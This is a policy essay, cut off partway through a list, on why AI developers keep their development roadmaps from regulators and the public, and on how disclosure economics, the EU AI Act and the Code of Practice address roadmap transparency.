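# Why AI developers withhold development roadmaps from outside overseers, and how safety frameworks and disclosure rules deal with that

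## What is a development roadmap, and who asks to see it?

A development roadmap is an AI company's plan for building more capable AI systems. The plans that matter most belong to frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, Google, and a few others. These companies have to plan far ahead, because a new model needs chips, electricity and buildings that suppliers can take years to deliver. A roadmap need not be a single document. Parts of it can sit in a budget, a supply contract, a slide deck for investors or a research team's list of goals. Between them, those papers would cover most of the following:

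- planned training runs and the computing power for them (a training run is the computation that produces a model, and engineers measure its size in arithmetic operations, or FLOP);
- research goals, sometimes with dates, such as OpenAI's aim of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028;
- expected capabilities, including dangerous ones;
- planned AI R&D automation, meaning how much of the research and engineering behind future models the company intends to hand to its existing models;
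- release dates, and which customers get access first.

A safety roadmap is a developer's plan for future safeguards. It is separate from the development roadmap, so a company can publish it and keep the development roadmap private.

### Plans, present state and past events

People who argue about openness in AI often don't distinguish between information about what a company plans to build, what it has built but not released, and what has already happened.

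Anthropic described its past, present and possible future progress in one passage of the papers for its share offering in autumn 2026. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the company acknowledged that it had not always noticed at once when its model development sped up. It also wrote that it had not found any current model to have crossed its internal threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", though it was still evaluating the data. It warned that it might reach the threshold soon. This warning is a forecast about future models, which is the sort of thing a roadmap contains.

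An overseer can respond to the admission about missed accelerations by asking why the company's monitoring failed, and to the statement about current models by having them tested. Only the forecast gives anyone time to prepare, and "soon" is too vague to help much with that.

Much of the demand for transparency concerns what developers have and do now. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) argue that governments cannot reliably determine which systems companies run internally, what those systems can do, how staff use them, or whether the company follows its own safety protocols. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) want the US government to require more transparency about companies' most capable internal systems, how they deploy them internally, and their security plans. A developer could meet nearly all of those requests without disclosing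 a training run scheduled for next year.

### From the decision to train to the release

The difference matters mainly because of timing. Suppose a developer decides in January to train a new model, starts training in April, gives the finished model to its own staff in August and begins selling it in November. Developers usually follow this order.

In January the company has no model to test, only a proposed size, a set of goals and a start date, and it can still change any of them easily. An overseer who saw the plan then could argue for a smaller or later run, or ask the company to strengthen its defences against theft before there is a model to steal. But the company has already made some choices. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes around $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years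 and cannot cancel most of them. Contracts like these put pressure on a company to use the capacity, but they do not commit it to any particular training run, since the same machines can serve customers.

Once training starts in April, the developer can save intermediate versions of the model, which an evaluator with access could test. An overseer can still ask for such tests, or for a pause if the results look bad. But stopping is now more expensive, because a company that abandons a run halfway loses much of what it has spent. Delaney and Acharya put the cost of frontier training runs at close to $1 billion in August 2025.

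Internal deployment, which Kwon and Casper define as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, starts in August. Staff often work with fewer safeguards than customers get. Some use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and a company may let the model write experimental code or launch its own training runs. Delaney and Acharya write that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months in internal use before release. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that performed at gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition and that it would not release to the public for months.

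An overseer who learns of the model in August can still press for tighter permissions, closer monitoring or a delayed launch, but nobody can undo the research that the model has already sped up. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment because a company's choices about internal use help determine which products exist later and how soon.

By November, the developer of the invented model still has to decide who gets it and with what restrictions. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that on November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as two variants, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and limited Mythos to organisations it had vetted for cybersecurity and biomedical research. Release also brings information that internal use never produces, from users, independent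 researchers, journalists and competitors. But an overseer who first hears of the invented model at its launch learns of it ten months after the decision to build it and three months after its first use.

Real development is less orderly than this. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems lack the fixed versions that customers demand, so a company can keep retraining them and connecting them to other systems with no obvious point to stop and check. Some models may never be released to the public, so an overseer who waits for a launch will learn nothing about them. The stages of successive models also overlap. The model that staff use in August may be writing code for the one whose training starts in the spring.

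### Who would use a roadmap, and for what

A regulator, meaning an agency with legal powers, would use a roadmap to decide where to look and when. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem for regulators without one, because they need information to oversee developers but can compel it only through oversight. They contrast AI with two older fields. Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission work on site at nuclear facilities, with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies must give the Food and Drug Administration detailed trial protocols before testing begins. The trial protocols are closer to a development roadmap because they describe plans, while the monitoring data describe current operations.

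Government institutes test models and advise, but they usually cannot block a release. The main American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which works with companies to evaluate models for national security risks before deployment. Delaney and Acharya propose extending these voluntary evaluations to earlier stages of development. An institute would then need some idea of which capabilities to expect, because a test for a new capability takes time to build and is of little use if it is ready only after the model is. They also suggest treating the months between a capability's first appearance inside a company and its public release as an "adaptation buffer", which would require someone outside the company to know when the capability first appears. During that time, cybersecurity firms, for example, could use the new model to find and patch weaknesses before attackers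 get access to it.

Independent evaluators do similar testing without government authority and also need lead time. Auditors check whether a company did what it committed to do, and a roadmap gives them a dated plan to compare its conduct with. They can confirm from records that safety tests took place, but without the original schedule it is much harder to establish whether the company brought the release forward by six weeks and cut the tests short to fit.

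Boards of directors are an intermediate case because they belong to the company but stand apart from its management. Before approving funding, a board could use a roadmap to ask whether safeguards will be ready when the next model is. How hard directors can push for an answer depends on who elected them. At Anthropic, a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, while the seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the shareholder vote, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

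Another group is the public, which includes voters, workers whose jobs may change, academic researchers and, lately, small shareholders. They could use a roadmap to judge whether the law is keeping up with AI, or to plan a career. They probably need less detail than anyone else on this list, but they are the hardest group to inform safely because rival developers can read anything made public.

### What outsiders learn by other routes

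Outsiders already know something about these companies' plans. Building frontier AI is very expensive, and investors want to know what their money is for.

OpenAI gave investors a target of $600 billion for computing in February 2026, and by July its presentation put the figure more than 40 percent higher, at $856 billion, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. According to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*, the Financial Times saw a company presentation with the higher total, which runs to the end of 2030, and a forecast that revenue would grow from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. The public knows these numbers because a newspaper obtained a document meant for investors. They give a fair idea of OpenAI's ambition, but the $856 billion combines the computing that trains models with the computing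 that runs them for customers, so readers can learn very little from it about how many training runs the company intends or when they will start.

A large AI data centre is harder to hide than a planning document because it needs land, construction permits and a connection to the power grid. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses satellite images, permits and other evidence to estimate the capacity of the biggest sites. Outsiders can use these estimates to anticipate a jump in computing power well before a new model appears, but not to learn what the owner or tenant will do with it.

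The newest and most detailed source is the registration statement, called a Form S-1, that a company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to sell shares to the American public. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on June 1, 2026. OpenAI announced its own confidential filing a week later, explaining, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it" (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*).

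Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing as "ill-advised" amid concerns about AI safety. In early November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought the company would be ready in 2027, according to the Russian trade publication Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*. Outsiders can therefore read Anthropic's prospectus but only press reports about OpenAI's plans.

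Anthropic's filing is most detailed on computing power. The November 10 version discloses $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest extends to 2045. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* describes an agreement to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and another worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Anthropic expects SpaceXAI to have delivered all the capacity in December 2026, after which Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, or roughly $37 billion a year. Anthropic spent a total of $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes.

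An outsider can thus date a very large increase in Anthropic's computing power to the month, and that information is part of a development roadmap. Some of its rivals knew already. Google and SpaceXAI develop competing models but also rent computing capacity to Anthropic, so each knows something about how much Anthropic has ordered and for when.

The disclosures about AI R&D automation are vaguer. In Thezvi's reading, the prospectus makes "closing the loop" the core of Anthropic's business plan and claims that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to get there. Closing the loop means reaching the point at which AI systems build and train their own successors. Anthropic also told investors that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Investors therefore learn what Anthropic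 is aiming for and why it is risky, but not when it expects to get there. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how far its models already contribute to their own development, places closing the loop on a timeline under the heading "20XX?".

The missing timetable makes some of the company's public promises hard to check. On the day the shares began trading, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety requires (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Thezvi had the impression from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. An outsider can't tell which is right without knowing how fast Anthropic had been planning to go.

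## Why do developers keep their plans to themselves?

Anthropic could settle that question by publishing its training schedule, but a company in its position has several reasons not to. Developers seldom explain why they withhold roadmaps, so most of the evidence comes from their warnings to investors, their general remarks about secrecy, and what they do. Some of their reasons justify keeping a roadmap off a public website but are weak grounds for refusing to show it to a regulator in confidence.

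### Competition, racing and plans that change

"There is a large competitive advantage to be gained from secrecy," David Robusto said in Tech Brew's *Report points to gaps in what tech companies share about AI models*. Robusto had compared the documentation of seven AI models for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which advocates AI regulation, so he had no obvious motive to excuse the companies. He was talking about models already on the market, but a plan for an unreleased model should be worth more to a rival, who would have time to act on it.

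A rival that saw a developer's plans could copy a promising research idea before the developer had gained anything from it, or rush out a competing product. If the rival also supplied the developer's computing capacity, it could use the plans in negotiations. Anthropic has warned investors that its cloud providers might favour their own AI products when they allocate capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A provider that knew which week Anthropic's next training run had to start could demand better terms.

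But competition is a better excuse for hiding some parts of a roadmap than others. A few pages describing a new training method might save a competitor months of work. The size of a computing budget is less useful to know, because the competitor still has to get the chips. Anthropic's prospectus revealed planned spending of $111 billion with Google and $31 billion with Microsoft, and up to $86 billion to rent chips from two smaller providers, Nscale and Lambda, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. The company had little choice about disclosing this once it decided to sell shares, but that decision suggests it was willing to accept its rivals knowing these numbers.

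Fear of helping competitors is a weak reason to withhold plans from a regulator, which has no competing model to improve. The company would still risk leaks, and officials might later take jobs with a rival, though its own engineers could also move to one.

A second worry is that announcing a big push could make other developers go faster. Anthropic said in a 2023 blog post that it rarely published its work on AI capabilities because it didn't want to advance the rate of progress. The same year, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested to TIME that the industry might have to stop publishing its findings openly. Both were discussing research results, but the argument applies to plans too. If a developer announced that it would hand most of its research to AI systems next spring, its rivals might bring their own dates forward, and the public would bear some of the risk.

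The companies' conduct doesn't fit well with the argument that publishing plans could set off a race. OpenAI has published a target date for its automated researcher, and Anthropic has told investors that it intends to close the loop. Few announcements seem more likely to set off a race, though a detailed schedule might be worse. Secrecy can also feed a race, since a company that can't see its rivals' plans may overestimate how far ahead they are. A developer can also tell a regulator about its plans without alerting competitors, so the argument applies only to publication.

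Plans can also change quickly. OpenAI raised its computing target steeply in five months. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic made several agreements with SpaceXAI between May and October, some amending earlier ones. An outsider relying on an old version of either plan would have been badly wrong within months. Robusto told Tech Brew that even documenting finished models takes a lot of time and resources, and that the pace of progress makes the documents hard to keep current.

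Investors seem to cope with changing plans. They get a dated forecast of what the company "expects", and later they get an updated one. A regulator could do the same, and it would probably learn more from the revisions than from the original plan. For example, if a developer brings a training run forward twice in three months, its safety staff have less time to prepare, and someone should ask whether they are ready. Publishing a plan carries a greater risk of misleading people, because old versions keep circulating and few readers check for new ones. Keeping a plan up to date takes work either way, but a company that already does this for its own managers only has to send the regulator a copy.

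### Theft, lawsuits and politics

Other reasons for secrecy also apply to regulators, at least in part. According to CBS News, Anthropic told investors that state-backed hackers might break into its systems, that people might apply for jobs under false identities to get at its secrets, and that outsiders might pressure employees into sharing data. Delaney and Acharya describe a 2023 case in which a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal communications and took something close to a roadmap, information about how its researchers design their models.

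They also explain that a foreign government trying to match the leading companies has to steal a model soon after training ends, because the developer may have something better by the time of the public release. A thief who had the training schedule would know when to try. Developers' defences may not be strong. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for AI developers, from level one, which stops amateur hackers, to level five, which stops the world's most capable attackers. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as in line with level two.

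A developer could address much of this concern by leaving out where the machines are, who has access to them and how the company stores the finished model. Those details would help a thief, but an overseer doesn't need them to understand what the model might be able to do, and when. The expected completion date is harder to deal with because it is useful to both.

Giving the plan to a government in confidence reduces the danger but does not remove it, because each additional copy could be stolen or lost. Delaney and Acharya report that in July 2025 a staff member of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. They still want the government to know more about what companies have internally, partly because no private company can match the government's expertise in defending against other states. That seems right as long as the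 agency holding the plans can keep them safe, and a developer is entitled to ask how it would do so.

Companies also keep quiet about their plans because a statement about the future can turn out to be wrong, and investors who lost money by relying on it may sue. Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft filing in June in a few sentences. It stated that it had not yet set the number or price of the shares and that the notice was not an offer to sell any, and it named the securities rule under which it was publishing the notice. A company this careful about announcing a filing is unlikely to volunteer the date of a training run.

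Fear of lawsuits can also lead a company to disclose a great deal about its risks. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that risk factors take up about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus. A general warning helps protect a company against the charge that it hid something, whereas shareholders could sue over a dated plan that the company fails to meet. This may be why investors learn that the company could reach a dangerous threshold "soon" but not when.

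Fear of being wrong can't be the whole explanation, though. Listed American companies report significant events on Form 8-K. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 of these filings that dealt with AI and found that about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided negative news. Companies that were mainly afraid of being wrong would presumably be careful with optimistic claims too. The sample covers listed companies in general, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed at the time, so it is better evidence of corporate habits than of how frontier developers behave.

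Like investors, people harmed by an AI system can sue. They could ask a court for the developer's internal documents, and a plan that listed the expected dangers of the next model would be strong evidence against the developer. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that engineers are often given legal advice not to put dangers in writing, and that companies have sometimes lost in court after discussing risks in documents the other side could obtain. Its example is the Grimshaw case, which was about the Ford Pinto's fuel tank.

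This discourages confidential disclosure about as much as publication. It even discourages writing the plan down, which is worse for a regulator, because an agency can't demand a document that nobody has written. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop where participants raised the case of a developer that reports a danger before it has a remedy. They suggested safe harbours, which are rules that protect a company from certain legal consequences if it reports in good faith. Without such protection, they thought, companies might have strong reasons to suppress what they know.

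*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues the opposite, that openness would protect careful companies. A developer with sound safety practices could point to them in court, and developers with suspect practices would have the most to fear from litigation. If so, liability gives the strongest reason for secrecy to the companies the public would most like to know about. But written evidence that a company foresaw a risk can hurt a careful company too. A developer that honestly recorded a one-in-fifty chance of an accident that later happened might look worse to a jury than one that never made an estimate. Limited protection therefore seems reasonable, provided that it covers the act of reporting and leaves the company liable for the harm itself.

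Finally, a company may fear that disclosing its plans would lead to new rules, hostile press coverage or angry customers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies usually limit what they disclose about their training data, which can conceal problematic practices, including the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. A plan for a training run has to include the data sources, so sharing it could reveal such a practice before it happened.

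This is the weakest reason from the public's point of view, because oversight has worked if a regulator learns something true and responds with a sensible rule. But governments don't always respond sensibly. Delaney and Acharya recall that after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, regulation became so strict that construction of new American nuclear plants stalled until 2013. They use the example to argue for setting standards before an accident, because they think an industry that waits for a disaster gets harsher treatment.

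A developer might also distrust the particular government asking. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let them use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court ruled in August that the government's actions were retaliatory, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Nolan. A company in that dispute could reasonably worry that officials would use a confidential roadmap against it. Anthropic might in some ways be safer publishing its roadmap than showing it only to the federal government. This worry is a reason to have an independent agency with narrow powers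 over what it receives, but it doesn't justify withholding roadmaps from everyone.

Some developers have been willing to notify governments privately. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (July 2025) recorded that Anthropic had promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than the company's standard level at the time. Google DeepMind aimed to share information with the authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed a material risk that it had not reduced. Both commitments concerned models that already existed. Extending them to planned models would give governments earlier notice, but that notice would be less certain because it would rest on the developer's expectations.

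### What silence costs a company

Economists have studied a simpler version of this problem since 1981, when Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that if disclosure costs nothing, nearly every company will reveal how good it is, even when no law requires it.

Suppose that each company has a quality between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the company knows its quality, and it can disclose it or stay silent, but it can't lie. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* calls this hard information, the kind that an auditor could certify. If every company stays silent, investors value each at the average, 0.5, so any company above 0.5 would gain by disclosing. Once those companies disclose, investors know that the silent ones lie between 0 and 0.5, and value them at 0.25. Companies between 0.25 and 0.5 then gain by disclosing, which lowers the average of those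 still silent to 0.125. This continues until only the very worst companies have nothing to gain by disclosing, so investors take silence as a sign of the lowest quality. Economists call this process unravelling.

Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 added a cost of disclosure, and the result changed. Call the cost c. A company with quality x that discloses ends up with x − c. Suppose that all companies below some threshold t stay silent. Their average quality is t/2, so that is what investors pay for a silent company. A company exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way, which means that

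t − c = t/2, and therefore t = 2c.

If disclosure costs 0.1, companies with a quality below 0.2 stay silent, and investors value each of them at the group's average, 0.1. A company with a quality of 0.15 stays silent because disclosure would leave it with only 0.05. If disclosure costs 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.6, and three in five companies stay silent. Even a fairly good company, with a quality of 0.55, does so, because it would get 0.25 by disclosing and 0.3 by staying silent. At a cost of 0.5 or more, no company discloses.

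Silence is still bad news in this model, since investors value the silent companies below the overall average of 0.5. But it becomes much less informative as the cost of disclosure rises. If rivals would make heavy use of a developer's roadmap, an outsider can't conclude that the plan is reckless just because the developer keeps it private. The example also shows the appeal of checking a plan without publishing it. If a confidential channel cut the cost from 0.3 to 0.1, the silent share would fall from 60 percent to 20 percent without forcing any company to disclose.

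Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that companies may also stay silent when investors don't know whether they have any information to disclose. Suppose that half of all companies don't know their own quality and can't prove that they don't. If they stay silent, investors can't distinguish these companies, whose average quality is 0.5, from those that are hiding something. In the same uniform example, companies that know their quality is below about 0.41 therefore stay silent even though disclosure is free. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) gives an equation that combines this problem with a fixed disclosure cost. With a cost of 0.1, the equation gives a threshold of about 0.52, compared with 0.2 when investors know that every company is informed.

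Dye's version fits roadmaps rather well. "We haven't decided yet" is often true in AI development, and outsiders can't tell when it isn't. Requiring a company to keep a written plan would help even if the company showed it to nobody, because the company could no longer claim to have no plan.

The simple model leaves out several things, starting with the fact that a plan is not hard information. An auditor can test a finished system or confirm that a company has ordered chips, but can't verify what the company intends to do. A developer could publish a cautious schedule while following an ambitious one, or publish an ambitious one to impress investors and frighten competitors.

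The model also has a single audience that agrees on what "quality" means, whereas developers have several audiences that may disagree. A plan to automate most research within a year might raise the share price and alarm a regulator, so investors would read silence as a sign of slow progress and the regulator would read it as a sign of haste. The model also includes only investors, who can lose money, and no bystanders whom a silent company might injure. It can therefore predict how much companies will disclose, but not how much they should.

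The cost of disclosure also differs between companies, as Bertomeu and colleagues stress. It depends on things that only the company knows, such as how easily others could replicate its technology. Disclosure can also bring benefits, such as showing a competitor that it is too far behind to bother competing. They tested a model with varying costs against managers' forecasts of company earnings. Managers had released a substantial amount of bad news, which older models rule out, and the estimates suggested that costs were high on average but differed widely between firms. They also prove that full disclosure can occur even when disclosing has a cost. If very bad outcomes are common enough, companies will accept that cost to avoid being mistaken for the worst cases. Careful AI developers might likewise disclose their plans if outsiders came to believe that some silent developers had catastrophic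 ones.

A developer may also withhold its plans because its competitors withhold theirs. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) models a group of firms that could each tell the others about attacks and weaknesses in their computer security. All might benefit if every firm shared, but each bears the downside of its own disclosure and can read the others' without making one. If the firms face this choice only once, none discloses. Real companies deal with each other repeatedly, and some AI developers do exchange information on risks through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which describes its continuing efforts in a May 2026 issue brief. But each developer is probably still waiting for another to share its roadmap first.

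### Hiding risks in other ways

The harm a company expects from disclosure can explain why it keeps quiet about something it knows, but not why it might arrange not to know, or try to discredit people who do. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, a paper by Ezell and Bucknall from the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, covers all three practices. Ezell and Bucknall observe that developers often control how people produce and share information about the risks of AI, and may have incentives to prevent, conceal or distort it. They sort the harmful practices into four categories.

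Information generation means influence over what research takes place and how. A developer that never forecasts the dangerous abilities of its next model has no forecast to withhold, and the legal advice against writing things down encourages this. Information visibility concerns who can see existing information, both inside and outside the company. It includes withholding a roadmap from a regulator or from the company's own safety staff.

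Perceived information credibility covers attempts to shape how people interpret evidence of risk and whether they trust it. An earlier paper, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), compares technology companies with cigarette makers and cites a Reuters report that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in AI research. The remaining category, information acknowledgment, covers avoiding or limiting recognition of a risk. Anthropic's prospectus is a mixed case. The company told investors that AI could pose existential risks to humanity, which few companies say of their own industry, but thezvi complains that the prospectus mentions these risks only briefly and downplays the danger.

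Ezell and Bucknall draw on patterns from the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries, where, as in AI, the company selling a product also carries out or pays for much of the research on its harms. Tobacco is the best-known case. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the necessary information came to light only through litigation, by which time the consequences for public health had been devastating. A legal settlement required the companies to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. The report also notes that the companies could distort public understanding even when evidence was available, so disclosure would not have been enough on its own.

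The comparison with tobacco companies fits some parts of a roadmap better than others. Those companies hid findings about a product that people were already smoking. Keeping the start date of a training run secret isn't similar, but a developer comes much closer if it privately expects its next model to help amateurs make a dangerous virus and says nothing. The history gives overseers an idea of what to look for, but it can't show that any particular AI company has behaved this way.

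Ezell and Bucknall set out seven kinds of policy that might help:

- better scientific oversight;
- changes to the rules on liability and immunity;
- risk assessments by people outside the company;
- limits on confidentiality protections;
- protection for whistleblowers and others who report risks;
- wider legal privileges, which keep certain documents out of court;
- compulsory experiments, so that a company can't avoid bad results by not looking.

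Some of these conflict, since limits on confidentiality make documents harder to hide but wider privileges let companies keep them from litigants. A government could sensibly want both if it let companies shield a frank risk assessment from lawsuits on condition that a regulator could read it. Without that condition, the privilege would just give companies another way to hide information.

### Legitimate and convenient secrets

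The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* accepts that companies should withhold some safety research, such as results that would help people cause harm, but calls for better ways to tell these cases from "unjustified hoarding". Roadmaps also need a way to tell justified secrecy from hoarding. Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because others lack it and that its owner guards. A secret kept purely for convenience can meet both conditions, so the law doesn't draw this distinction.

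A developer that wants to keep part of its plans secret should first be able to say who could do harm with the information, and how. A competitor could use a new training method to build a better model, but it is much harder to think of how anyone could do harm with the dates of safety tests. The developer should also be able to say why the danger applies to whoever is asking. The risk that competitors would copy a plan is not a reason to withhold it from an agency that doesn't compete, unless the developer has grounds to expect a leak.

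Some of Anthropic's rivals know parts of its plans because they are also its suppliers, and OpenAI's investors have seen its spending forecasts. A developer that has shared a figure with a rival or a few hundred investors can't credibly tell a regulator that the same figure is too sensitive to share outside the company. But sharing information with a supplier under contract reveals it to fewer people than publishing it does, so this argument supports confidential disclosure more than it supports a public roadmap.

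How long a company keeps its plans secret, and which ones, can also indicate whether it is protecting commercial information or its reputation. A launch date is no longer useful to competitors after the launch, so a company with nothing else to protect could then release its original schedule for comparison with what happened. If it refuses, it may be protecting its reputation. The same suspicion arises when a company announces ambitious goals and favourable forecasts but withholds unfavourable forecasts as commercially sensitive.

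The invented developer that decides in January to start a training run in April has a good case for keeping its new training method from the public, and probably from the regulator too, which doesn't need it. It has a weaker case for hiding the run's size and approximate date from the public, especially if its suppliers know both. If it expects the model to be much better at breaking into computer systems, it may have reason not to say so publicly in January, because criminals would find out too. But the regulator needs to know, and the only serious objections to telling it are the risks of leaks, lawsuits and political misuse.

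## What do the laws in force make developers disclose?

None of the laws in force would make that developer hand over its plan in January. European law comes closest. It requires developers to report a very large model, often while they are still training it, and most of the leading companies have signed a code under which they forecast when their models will become more dangerous. American state laws deal mainly with finished models, although California's also applies to models used only inside the company. The European rules cover those models less clearly.

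### Early notice in Europe

The European Union's *AI Act* puts its strictest duties on general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can competently perform many different tasks. Systemic risk means, roughly, large-scale danger from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can test those capabilities before a model exists, so Article 51 also presumes that a model is in this class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP).

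According to the European Commission's *Article 52* (text as of July 27, 2026), a developer must notify the Commission without delay, and no more than two weeks after its model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". A passage in the Act's preamble, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, explains why the duty can begin before the model meets the condition. Training takes a lot of planning, and companies allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. Early notice lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, anticipate what is about to reach the market.

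For the largest models, even the first trigger comes early. A 120-day run of 10²⁷ operations at a steady pace passes 10²⁵ a little over a day after it starts. The second trigger could come earlier still, but it is harder to date. A developer that has chosen the size of a run and reserved the machines can still change its mind, so its lawyers could argue that nobody "knows" the model will pass the threshold until training begins. The preamble's remark about allocating computing power in advance supports the opposite reading.

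In the notice, the developer has to supply only the information needed to show that its model meets the condition. That need not include what the model is for, when training will finish or how staff will use it. The developer may also argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can reject the argument. If the Commission finds a model that nobody reported, it can add the model to the class. It must also publish a list of models in the class, while protecting trade secrets.

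A notice also reveals less about a developer's ambitions as models grow. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a July 2025 statement by the experts who led the drafting of the EU's code for these models. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. Anyone who follows the industry already expects OpenAI's next flagship to exceed 10²⁵ operations, so the Commission would learn more from knowing by how much.

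The duty may also not cover every model in training. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, explains that the Act regulates only models on the EU market and excludes those that companies use for research, development or prototyping before then. Yet under Article 52, some developers are expected to give notice before training ends. These provisions are reasonably compatible when a company is training a model it means to sell in Europe, but they are hard to reconcile when it hasn't decided whether to sell the model, as may be the case early in a project.

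### Forecasts under the Code of Practice

The Act states most of its duties in general terms. Developers can meet them by following a voluntary code, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

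Most of the provisions about the future in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* are in that chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). Each company that signs the code writes a Safety and Security Framework. For most of the severe risks it identifies, the company defines tiers, which are measurable levels of capability. For example, one tier might be the ability to help trained scientists make a dangerous virus, and the next the ability to help amateurs do it. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, and the company must describe the safeguards it would need at each tier.

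Under Measure 1.1, signatories must then include "estimates of timelines" in the framework. For each risk that has tiers, they must state when they "reasonably foresee that they will have a model that exceeds" the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. An estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other developers. Signatories must justify each estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

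A developer could comply by writing that it saw a 20 percent chance of reaching the next biological tier by March, 50 percent by September and 80 percent by the following June. With that estimate, an agency would know roughly how long it had to build tests, and it could ask whether the safeguards for the next tier would be ready by March. The wording also covers when a company will *have* the model, which may be months before anyone can buy it.

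But the company defines the tiers itself. If it sets the next one very high, it can truthfully forecast a distant date even if its models will become much more dangerous before then. It can also rely on industry-wide forecasts, which may differ from what its own researchers expect. The estimate covers dangerous capabilities but not the training runs behind them. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has a section for these forecasts, "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". Developers can use it as a template, but the quality of the estimates will depend on how candid developers are.

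Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it. They must confirm it within four weeks of the Article 52 notice and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. They must also reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if there are signs it is no longer adequate, and consider how they expect to develop and use models over the next 12 months. The code doesn't require them to send this assessment to the AI Office automatically, but they must keep records of important risk decisions and supply them on request.

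The closest thing to a development roadmap is in the Model Report, a separate document about a particular model. Measure 7.1 requires the developer to describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing, overseeing or testing other models. This covers part of what an overseer would want to know about AI R&D automation. Measure 7.3 then asks for "a high-level description" of the following:

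- the techniques and resources the developer intends to use to improve the model over the next six months, including other AI systems;
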